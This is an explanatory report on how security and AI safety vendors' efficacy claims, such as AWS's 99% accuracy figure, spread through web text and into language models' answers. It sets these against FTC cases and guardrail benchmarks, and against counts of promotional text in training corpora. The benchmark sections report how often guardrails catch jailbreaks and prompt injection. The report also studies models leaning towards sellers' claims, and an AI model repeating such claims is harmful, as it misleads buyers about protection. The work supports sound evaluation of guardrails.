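# Vendor marketing in web text and what AI models say about security and safety products

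## How vendor text reaches a language model, and what counts as a model's belief

Vendor marketing content is text that a seller writes, pays for or commissions to promote its product, wherever it appears. For security and AI safety tools, this text often includes an efficacy claim, a statement of how well the product works. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from web pages and often search the web while answering, so they can pick up these claims either way. A buyer who asks an LLM about a product may then mistake the seller's claims for independent advice.

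A bank planning a customer chatbot might ask a language model how well Automated Reasoning checks works. This product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, is a guardrail, meaning software that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), published on 6 August, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), adds an endorsement from the consultancy PwC, which worked with AWS on the launch. Neither page identifies the test that produced the 99% figure.

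Amazon's researchers published a test of their checker in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues. Language models first translate a policy document into logical rules. Several models then independently translate the chatbot's answer into the same logic, and a solver program works out whether the answer follows from the rules. At the strictest setting, all three translations must agree before the checker approves anything. On one question-answering dataset, the checker at this setting approved 169 valid statements and 10 invalid ones, and withheld approval from 962 valid statements and 548 invalid ones. Percentages calculated from these 1,689 decisions differ widely depending on what one counts.

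| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals | 99.4% |
| Precision | Share of approvals that were right | 94.4% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were right | 42.4% |
| Recall | Share of valid statements that won approval | 14.9% |

A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness and 33% on accuracy. Soundness is still a reasonable target. An and colleagues accepted low recall to make wrong approvals rare, because an airline whose chatbot promises a refund in error may have to pay it. But a bank that reads "accuracy at detecting correct responses" will expect something close to the bottom row of the table. The advertised 99% may be the soundness figure, but this is an inference. The numbers match, but AWS was advertising the figure three months before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted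 the first version of the paper on 12 November. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), published nine days later, repeated the claim about detecting correct responses.

By then other sites had picked up AWS's claim. *Say Goodbye to AI Hallucinations* (Allen, 2025), a trade-site item from the week after the launch, dropped the words "up to" and gave 99% as fact. *The cure?* (tecRacer, 2025), from a cloud consultancy based in Germany, reprinted AWS's sentence and then warned that the matter was complicated.

 

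CloudThat's *Minimize AI Hallucinations with Automated Reasoning Checks* presented the figure as accuracy "in detecting factual errors", which is a different skill from recognising correct answers. By May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* listed an unqualified 99% for detecting hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a model). Several sources therefore appear to agree, but they all derive from one company's sentence.

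### The forms of marketing and the products

Some forms of vendor text are easy to recognise. A product page on the seller's site describes the product, a press release announces it to journalists, and a white paper argues at length for an approach that the seller offers. A seller may also publish a ranked list of the best tools in its field, with its own product at or near the top.

Sponsored articles are harder to spot. A company pays for them, but they are laid out like the publication's own writing. The trade often calls them thought leadership. In its guide *Native Advertising* (2015), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes a hypothetical vacuum-cleaner maker that pays an online magazine for an article on how technology has changed housekeeping. The article's "coolest innovations" include one that only the sponsor sells. The FTC wants such an article clearly labeled, because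 readers are likely to give a text less credit when they know it is an advertisement. But it does not count every paid article as advertising. If a shoe company sponsors a feature on beautiful holiday spots that promotes no shoes, the article itself needs no label.

The definition of vendor marketing content excludes unpaid retellings and technical documentation. Allen's item repeats AWS's claim, but nothing shows that AWS paid for it, so it counts here as a retelling. Vendors write technical documentation for a different purpose, and they can be franker in it than in their advertising. In its user guide, AWS warns that a "valid" result covers only what the customer's rules capture, so a student's claim that a fake doctor's note excuses late homework might pass if no rule covers whether the note is genuine.

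A web address is a poor guide to who wrote a text and who paid for it. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry leading safeguards* (2025) is hosted at a Hong Kong university's address but appears to be AWS's own promotional post. The 88% figure in its title also appears elsewhere with different meanings. According to the title, the product blocks up to 88% of harmful content. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, at the same address, it blocks up to 88% more harmful content, and AWS's news blog gives the figure as "up to 88% accuracy". Scholarly sites carry promotional material as well. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark paper for a guardrail named Gate, objects that a published figure for its rival Lakera Guard came from Lakera's internal test, with settings tuned for each customer. The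 objection may well be fair, but it comes from a competitor's side.

This report considers security products, such as antivirus software, and AI safety tools, which companies sell to make AI use safer. These tools include guardrails, deepfake detectors and detectors of AI-written text. *BELLS-O* (2026), a research benchmark for systems that supervise language models, covers several guardrails that a buyer might ask about, including Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Protect AI's LLM Guard.

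Advertisements that an AI company sells inside its own chatbot are different from vendor claims that reach the model through web pages. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below the response with the advertiser's name. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI says they are always labeled and do not influence the answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports over 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries. A vendor's claim that comes from a web page appears inside the answer without a label, and the vendor does not have to pay the AI company.

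### Two routes from a page to an answer

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. Developers collect a large number of crawled web pages, called a web corpus, and train the model to predict each fragment of text from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. The finished model tends to continue certain phrases in certain ways, but it doesn't store the pages as a library would. If many pages in the corpus follow the name of AWS's product with "99%", the model becomes more likely to do the same, with no record of where the number came from. Counting can show how much promotional text these corpora contain.

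Retrieval happens later, while the user waits. The system turns the question into search queries, fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input before the model writes its answer. A product that came out after the developers collected their corpus can appear in an answer only through retrieval. The answer to the bank's question depends heavily on whether the search returns the announcement, a retelling that omits its "up to", the user guide with its warnings, or the paper with its 14.9%.

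Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed both routes. They collected daily answers to commercial questions, mostly about US home internet, for 90 days, then replayed the questions through the engines' APIs to see which searches each engine ran. ChatGPT's own search had just returned all 22,315 of the pages it cited. But 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of a brand that the question had not named had no cited page to support them.

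Some of the names in that 46% may have come from pages that ChatGPT read but did not cite, rather than from memory, since it consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Chen and Koudas found better evidence for memory in a second probe, where they asked the model for recommendations with search switched off. When a brand appeared in those answers, ChatGPT included it in its later searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% when the brand did not appear. What a model absorbed in pretraining therefore influences which pages it fetches, so the routes are not independent.

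The study's second market, software for architecture and construction firms, is probably more like the guardrail market, because it consists of small vendors that the model behind ChatGPT had learned little about. In that market, a cited third-party page that named a vendor multiplied the vendor's odds of being mentioned in the answer by about 40, compared with about four for the internet providers. By analogy, a guardrail start-up would depend mostly on retrieval, while AWS could benefit from both retrieval and training data. However, the study used small models, and it tracked which brands the answers mentioned, not whether they repeated the brands' efficacy claims.

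### What a model believes

If the model tells the bank "about 95%", it may give a different answer when the bank asks again. In this report, "model belief" means what a model asserts consistently across rewordings of a question, with no claim about inner experience.

*Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) required consistent answers to paraphrases and correct answers about implications, so a system that believes eagles are birds should also say that eagles lay eggs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, but cautions that question-answering gives only limited evidence of belief. Early models did poorly on consistency. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), a model gave the same answer to both halves of a paraphrase pair 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. *The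 MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, reports that larger models pass consistency checks more often. It also notes that researchers still dispute whether models have beliefs at all.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the dispute into a question of prediction. They treat belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree to which a model takes something to be true, which any single output reveals only noisily. For a yes-or-no decision j, their equation is

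logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constant α_j sets how ready the model is to say yes to that prompt, and β_j sets how sharply its choice depends on the belief. Smolin and Wilder put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

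For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes in the right order in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Asking a capable model directly for a probability was also a fairly good measure of its belief. The method applies to guardrails, but the figures do not, because none of the cases concerned a product and a detection rate is not a yes-or-no fact. A researcher who wants to know what a model believes about AWS's checker should ask how accurate the checker is, how many of 100 correct answers it would approve, and whether a bank could rely on it alone, repeating each question several times.

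The researcher should also do this with search off and again with search on. Search adds its own variation. Chen and Koudas found that two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages. An answer that changes with the pages is evidence about retrieval that day, but only weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

### How far an answer follows the vendor

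Once a model's figure is stable, it needs a yardstick. The one used throughout places the model between the independent test and the vendor:

Weight on the vendor's figure = (model's figure − tested figure) / (vendor's figure − tested figure)

A weight of 0 means the model's answer matches the test result, and a weight of 1 means it matches the vendor's claim. In a hypothetical case, a vendor advertises that its guardrail catches 99% of attacks, an independent test finds 80%, and a model consistently answers 95%. The weight is (95 − 80) / (99 − 80) = 15/19, or 0.79, so the model's answer is about four-fifths of the way from the test result to the vendor's claim. A buyer who relies on that answer would expect 5 of every 100 attacks to get through, when 20 did in the test.

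The formula can't be used when no independent test exists, which is common with new products. It also fails when the vendor's figure and the tested figure are equal, because the denominator is then zero, and it becomes erratic when they are nearly equal. Both figures must also measure the same thing. For example, if a model answers 90% for AWS's checker, its weight on the advertised 99% is 0.84 when the tested figure is the checker's accuracy (42.4%), but a meaningless 23.5 when it is the checker's soundness (99.4%). "Up to" claims are also hard to compare with test results, because they state a ceiling and a test usually reports an average.

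Even a sound weight of 0.79 doesn't show what caused it. The model may have learned from the vendor's pages, but a model that answers 95% for every reputable product would get the same weight without having seen any marketing. Three questions therefore need separate evidence: whether web corpora and search results contain vendor marketing, and how much; whether models' answers show a commercial slant, meaning a systematic lean towards sellers' claims relative to independent evidence; and whether the marketing text causes that slant. Only an experiment that changes the text and holds everything else fixed can answer the third question, since a corpus may contain many brochures that a model has learned to discount.

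## What vendors claim about security and safety products, and what tests and regulators found

To see whether a model's answer is closer to the seller's figure or to a tested one, a researcher needs products that someone other than the seller has checked. Consumer regulators examine a handful of suspicious claims in depth, while benchmarks compare dozens of products on the same inputs. Each has its own gaps, and together they cover only a small part of what a buyer might ask a language model about.

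### Three claims that the FTC challenged

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised on its website that the detector could tell human from machine writing "with 98.3% accuracy" and had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% was their result on academic text. They also published their results on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written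 passages.

The FTC made a different error when it announced the case in April 2025. It gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text, and one of its officials said the product did "no better than a coin toss". But 53% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. A coin toss would flag half of the AI texts and also half of the human ones. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, which the complaint does not specify, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts.

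Even so, 74.5% is far below the 98.3% that Workado claimed. But an auditor who used the press release's 53% as the tested accuracy, instead of 74.5%, would distort an audit of a language model by reporting a much stronger commercial slant from the same answer. For example, if a model put the detector's accuracy at 90%, its weight on the vendor's figure would be 0.82 using 53% and 0.65 using 74.5%.

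In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence and email its customers about the settlement. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), it must also describe the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, and most of the order lasts 20 years. CyberScoop noted that Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

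Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless belongings. More than 800 US schools have them. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the machine's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. One missed knife refutes the claim to detect all weapons but doesn't give a detection rate, so the case can't supply the tested figure that the weighting formula needs. It does show why a detection claim means little without the false-alarm rate at the same sensitivity setting.

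The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its detection, false alarms or test results, and gave certain schools the right to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Holyoak (2024), one of the FTC's commissioners, supported the complaint but objected to the cancellation right. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

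The third company, accessiBe, sells accessWidget, a plug-in meant to make websites usable by people with disabilities. It claimed that AI would bring any site into line with the international accessibility guidelines within 48 hours. Although accessiBe doesn't sell a security product, the case is relevant here because the claim appeared in paid articles. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, the company paid the website Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a "review" and approved the text before publication. The site disclosed the partnership in small print at the end, and only after readers complained. accessiBe also paid $850 for an article on uxplanet.org. It sometimes asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored", and it hired a marketing company to generate many similar reviews and to push criticism down in Google's results. During this time, its own testers were finding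 errors on nearly every site they checked.

In April 2025, the FTC approved a final order that requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from misrepresenting reviews and articles as independent opinions. The order also requires accessiBe to clearly disclose any connection to endorsers that readers would not expect, according to the FTC's explanation of the proposed terms. accessiBe disagreed with the allegations and said it settled to avoid a lengthy legal process.

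Many of the paid articles were still online when the FTC wrote its complaint, often without adequate disclosure. A crawler that collected them would have stored advertisements formatted as reviews, from websites the seller doesn't own. The order binds accessiBe and doesn't apply to copies that AI developers have already downloaded. It is reasonable to suspect that sellers of AI safety tools place articles in the same way, because they can use the same trade publications and marketing agencies, but this case is not evidence that they do.

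All three companies settled, so no court weighed the evidence. The FTC also chooses which claims to pursue, so its cases can't show what share of vendors make false or unsupported efficacy claims. They do show that such claims appear on the web, some of them under other people's names.

### Independent tests of guardrails

Benchmarks come closer to a fair sample because they test products that nobody has accused of anything. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five guardrails: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Protect AI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. They assembled 990 plain prompts, some harmless, some borderline and some harmful, across 11 kinds of harm. They also made more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded or disguised to get past a model's safety rules. For comparison, they asked general-purpose models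 such as GPT-4 whether each prompt was harmful.

| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper appears to have swapped the headings of its two detection columns, judging by its separate breakdown of direct requests, and the table above corrects this. The most striking case is LLM Guard, which caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but no direct requests in nine of the 11 categories. Its maker could truthfully advertise the 80%, but a bank that wanted a general filter for harmful requests would get almost no protection from it.

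A vendor could fairly reply that a jailbreak detector shouldn't be expected to catch plain requests. Mariaccia and colleagues assumed that detecting misuse is one general ability, so they scored every product on everything. The comparison with GPT-4 also has a weakness, because GPT-4, which ranked first, had supplied the first labels for the prompts. The team tried to guard against this with human reviewers and a separate evaluation set.

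*BELLS-O*, a June 2026 successor that Mariaccia also worked on, partly reverses the earlier result. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, and most of the specialised products were tested only on the job they were built for. In content moderation (recognising harmful requests and answers), the best specialised guardrails now match the best general models. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. The specialised systems were typically about five times faster.

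Specialised detectors also did well on prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into the text a model processes. Lakera Guard and PIGuard caught 95.6% and 92.1% of these attacks, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked them to look for harm rather than injected instructions.

On jailbreaks, the general models kept their lead overall. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, which were innocent requests written in the style of a jailbreak. *BELLS-O* counts these prompts as harmless because of what they request, but a company that would rather block anything resembling an attack could count the same alerts as correct. Some of the gap between a vendor's figure and an independent one can therefore come from a disagreement about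 what the product should do, and an auditor has to settle that before treating the gap as exaggeration.

Independent tests can also be flawed. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. The researchers had generated part of the test text with a related Mistral model, and they suspected that the similar style had raised the score. After they paraphrased the text with a different model, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The researchers found the error because the result looked too good, and vendors have less reason to question such a result for their own products.

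Some vendors also publish benchmarks. *BELLS-O* describes the AI Guardrails Index, a comparison of 24 systems by Guardrails AI, whose own products rank first in most categories. The ranking may be accurate, but it is still a vendor's claim, so a researcher measuring commercial slant can't use it as the independent standard.

None of these results applies to deepfake detectors, which work on images, video and sound. The students' figures in the Workado case show that an AI-text detector's accuracy on one kind of writing may not hold for another, but they come from a single model trained on the output of an early ChatGPT.

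### A true figure that misleads

Even an accurate, well-tested figure can mislead a buyer. Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of attacks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests (its false-alarm rate). A bank uses it on a chatbot that receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of which are attacks.

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,010 |

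The guardrail raises 10,980 alerts, and 990 of them are real. That is 9%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are attacks, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

When attacks are rare, p is tiny and the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most alerts are false even though f is small. The vendor could also advertise 99% accuracy, since the guardrail classifies 990,000 of the million requests correctly, but a product that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

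This problem is usually hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up a much larger share of their requests than of ordinary traffic. The request set in *BELLS-O* has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. The same hypothetical guardrail would raise 1,089 correct alerts and 3 false ones there, so 99.7% of its alerts would be correct.

The test also used too few harmless prompts to firmly separate Qwen3Guard from the hypothetical guardrail whose alerts are 91% false. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300, but a system with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag none of 300 random harmless prompts about one time in twenty. PIGuard's measured false-alarm rate on prompt injection was 0.3%. If it kept that rate and its 92.1% detection rate on the bank's traffic, it would raise 921 correct alerts and 2,997 false ones, so 24% of its alerts would be correct.

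Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If the chatbot just asks the customer to rephrase, the bank stops nearly every attack and annoys about one customer in a hundred, which may be acceptable. If staff have to read each flagged request, they will read 11 for every attack they find. The 99% figure is correct, but it doesn't measure how far a buyer can trust an alert. A language model could wrongly give it as the answer to that question without contradicting anything on the vendor's page, so an audit that only checks whether a model's figures match published ones would miss the mistake.

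### The 80% ransomware figure

Vendors also publish figures about the threats that their products address. These figures help sell products by making the need look more urgent, though they aren't claims about how well the products work. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors were affiliated with MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company that one of them had co-founded. The paper appeared on MIT's website.

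Siegel and colleagues recorded 2,811 attacks and labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled". They reached the 80.83% figure by adding up all the attacks by those groups, from LockBit's 815 down to Funksec's 74, and dividing the sum, 2,272, by the total. This method counts every attack by a labelled group, whether or not AI had any part in it, so the percentage depends on which groups were labelled.

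For four of the groups, including the two largest, the paper's table cites only advisories from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. None of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025), an article on the blog of the security vendor Socket. Without those four groups, the total falls from 2,272 to 565, or 20% of the attacks. For a fifth group, Akira, the table cites a page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper studied. Without Akira, 251 attacks remain, or 9%. That figure still includes every attack by the remaining groups, whether or not anyone had found that AI was used in it.

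Later articles stated the claim more strongly than the paper did. The paper's list of statistics describes the attacks only as "linked to AI-enabled Threat Actors". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote on a security trade site in September that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, a blog post syndicated across a network of security sites, put the figure in the headline and linked to the PDF at MIT. According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, MIT Sloan also published a post in September, titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". As with AWS's 99%, several pages that seemed to support the claim independently relied on a single source.

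Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in October, and Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, agreed. In remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont cites incident responders, who report that intruders mostly get in with stolen passwords or through devices that nobody has updated. This is good evidence against the paper's account of autonomous AI attackers. But the true share of attacks that involved AI in those years remains unknown, and these reports can't supply it, because a criminal who gets in with a stolen password may still have used AI to write the message used to steal it.

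MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, a revised version was in preparation. Retellings of the original remained online, and Gooding's article now links to an archived copy of the paper.

It is not clear whether AI tools repeated the figure. Once the criticism reached the news, a tool with web access could find the rebuttal as easily as the claim. A model answering from training data alone might still repeat the 80%, especially if its developers collected that data in September, after the headlines but before the withdrawal.

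### What vendors can say in their defence

Vendors have information that outside testers lack. A company that runs a guardrail for thousands of customers sees real attacks as they arrive, along with ordinary requests, while *BELLS-O* used no traffic from real deployments. A vendor's 99% may be an honest result on data that better resembles the buyer's own, but neither the buyer nor a benchmark author can tell whether it is. A large private dataset also does not settle much by itself. The ransomware paper used 2,811 incidents, and its weak point was the label it gave the groups.

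Outside benchmarks also leave out some products. Anthropic has reported strong internal results for its constitutional classifiers, filters that it trains from a written set of rules and places around its own models. Mariaccia and colleagues could not get access to them, and *BELLS-O* excluded them because other companies cannot install them in their own systems. A claim is not false just because nobody has been able to test it. But a researcher who studies commercial slant has to leave such products out, so the sample contains a larger share of open-source guardrails. Four of the five products in the 2025 benchmark were open-source guardrails, and their makers may advertise differently from a firm that relies on subscription revenue.

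Results also depend on settings. Qwen3Guard's 94.9% comes from its strict mode, in which the benchmark also counts prompts the product marks "controversial" as harmful. Lakera Guard ran on its default settings, whereas the internal Lakera figure that Gate's makers objected to came from settings tuned for each customer. Both Lakera figures can be right, but a buyer who never adjusts the product will probably get results closer to the default figure.

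Vendors' claims sometimes hold up. In 2025, a company selling specialised guardrails would have struggled to justify them against a general model with a one-line instruction. By mid-2026, the best specialised guardrails were as accurate as general models at content moderation and much faster, so sellers who argue for them now have independent support. A language model that still tells buyers that general models are better would be repeating an outdated independent finding, and an auditor relying on the older benchmark would mark a correct, vendor-friendly answer as biased.

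A fair comparison therefore needs advertised and tested figures for the same version of a product, at the same settings, on the same kind of material. Very few pairs meet that standard. Workado's 98.3% and the students' 74.5% come close, since both are accuracy figures for the same model and differ only in the text it classified. Neither guardrail benchmark compares its results with the rates vendors advertise, so anyone measuring an AI model's slant on guardrails would first have to collect those claims and match them to the tests one by one.

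## How much training text is promotional, and who wrote it

A vendor's claim can affect what a model learns in pretraining only if the web corpus includes a page that makes the claim. The companies behind the best-known chatbots rarely publish their corpora, so researchers count promotional text in open ones. They classify pages by how they look because a crawled page seldom shows who paid for it. The resulting shares estimate how much text looks promotional, which only partly overlaps with vendor marketing.

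### Two counts of the general web

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, sorted English web pages by register, a kind of text defined by its purpose and situation. The pages came from HPLT v2, a corpus built from the crawls of two non-profits, the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. A classifier scored each page for nine main registers and gave it the label of every register that scored above 0.4. The "informational persuasion" register, which covers advertisements and commercial sites, has about 421 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 15% of the 2,849 billion total for the nine registers.

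That percentage is a rough estimate because a page can pass the threshold for two registers or for none, so the sum of the nine may count some pages twice and leaves others out. The published figures also don't seem to follow a single counting rule. "Description" is a subdivision of the register "informational description", yet it has 781 billion tokens and its parent has only 695 billion. This may be because the figures for the main registers omit pages with two labels. If so, the 421 billion would exclude a white paper that both informs and sells.

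*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a different scheme, called WebOrganizer. It assigned one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats to every page in a 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl that had already gone through basic cleaning. A large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled 80,000 pages, and a much smaller classifier trained on those labels then labelled the whole corpus. The classifier chose the same format as the large model 92% of the time on pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, but about a fifth of pages fell below that threshold.

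Four of the formats are close to marketing, and together they make up 18.8% of the corpus. The largest is "product page", which describes and promotes a product or service, at 11.5%. "Organizational news", which covers press releases and organisations' blog posts, makes up 3.4%, "spam and ads" 2.2%, and organisations' "about" pages 1.7%.

The true amount of vendor marketing could be higher or lower than this total. The total includes university course descriptions, which count as product pages, and announcements by government agencies. It omits any paid text in the other 20 formats, such as ranked lists of products (3.1%), news articles (9.0%) and personal blogs (22.9%, the largest format). The two schemes have different category boundaries, so the closeness of 15% and 18.8% is partly luck. Roughly a sixth of the text in these corpora appears to have a form that organisations use to present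 or sell themselves. Neither count isolates pages about security products, where the share could be quite different.

### What general quality filters remove

Developers generally filter crawled text for quality before training on it, and they usually judge quality by the resulting model's benchmark scores. By that standard, commercial text does badly. Myntti and colleagues trained a separate small model on each register, with up to 100 billion tokens each, and tested them all on the same nine benchmarks of commonsense, science and general knowledge. The model trained only on informational persuasion averaged 39.3%, compared with 45.7% for a model trained on an unfiltered sample. Only machine-translated text and a register of song lyrics and poems produced worse models.

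So developers have a reason to cut commercial text whether or not its claims are true. The experiment is weaker evidence that commercial text damages a normal model, because the researchers never added informational persuasion to a mixture of registers. They tried several mixtures, the best of which scored 47.5%. None of the nine tests included questions about how well a product works.

In the same experiments, adding "Opinion" text, which covers reviews and opinion blogs, to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average score from 46.6% to 47.5%. Paid text can go unnoticed in this category. The "reviews" that accessiBe paid for would probably be classified as opinion, so a developer who followed these results would keep them while discarding the company's product page.

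Wettig and colleagues measured how two widely used filters affect each format. FineWeb-Edu is a small model, trained on a larger model's ratings, that scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores text by how closely it resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. With each filter, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

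| Format | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organizational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organizational "about" page | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Total of these four | 18.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Ranked list or other "listicle" | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

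The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext filters both remove most openly promotional text. Each keeps 15% of tokens overall, but FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 5% of the tokens in product pages and DCLM-fasttext about 4%. Technical documentation, which can be franker than advertising, makes up a larger share of the text after filtering.

DCLM-fasttext cuts organizational news, such as press releases and company blogs, to less than a fifth of its former share, while FineWeb-Edu leaves about three-quarters of it. Neither filter changes the share of ranked lists much. A vendor's list of the ten best guardrails that ranks its own product first is therefore much more likely to stay in the corpus than the product page it links to.

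Both filters select pages by their text, not by who published them (a later section covers filtering by source), and marketing can be written to look educational. A white paper that explains prompt injection for ten pages before recommending a product may well score high for educational value. If the format classifier labels it a "knowledge article", it joins a group whose share FineWeb-Edu raises from 3.6% to 15.2%. The filters could therefore reduce the amount of visible marketing and still raise the proportion of disguised marketing in what remains. The format counts can't show whether this happens, because the classifier that produces them would also mislabel well-disguised marketing.

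### Corpora built for security models

Some developers train models specifically for security work, and they describe their sources in more detail. Their corpora are the closest available evidence on text about security products, although the models are small compared with the leading chatbots.

*PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus from Trend Micro, which sells security software. The hand-picked part, Primus-Seed, has 190.9 million tokens, and 65.8 million of them (34%) come from the websites of well-known security companies. Most of the rest is short records of software vulnerabilities that Trend Micro's experts collected. Company sites supply 73% of the tokens that the team crawled from websites or took from official data releases. Vendors' share of that text may be higher, because a separate category for blogs and news also includes posts by security companies.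 Marketing may make up less than 73%, though, since the company pages include technical documentation and answers to common questions as well as product descriptions.

Trend Micro then used the seed to find more security text in FineWeb, a large cleaned corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The team trained a small classifier to distinguish the seed documents from ten times as many random FineWeb pages, then used it to score every page in FineWeb from 0 to 1. To choose a cut-off, the team sampled 50 pages from each band of scores and asked GPT-4o whether they were about cybersecurity. Below a score of 0.003, most of the sampled pages were not. The team kept everything above that score, 15.3 billion tokens, and removed duplicates, which left 2.57 billion.

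This procedure could favour vendors. The classifier learns whatever separates the seed from the random pages, which includes the way security companies write as well as the topic. A vendor's page about email protection resembles the seed in both subject and style, while a forum thread of complaints about the same product resembles it only in subject. GPT-4o's check wouldn't reveal the difference, because it covered only the topic.

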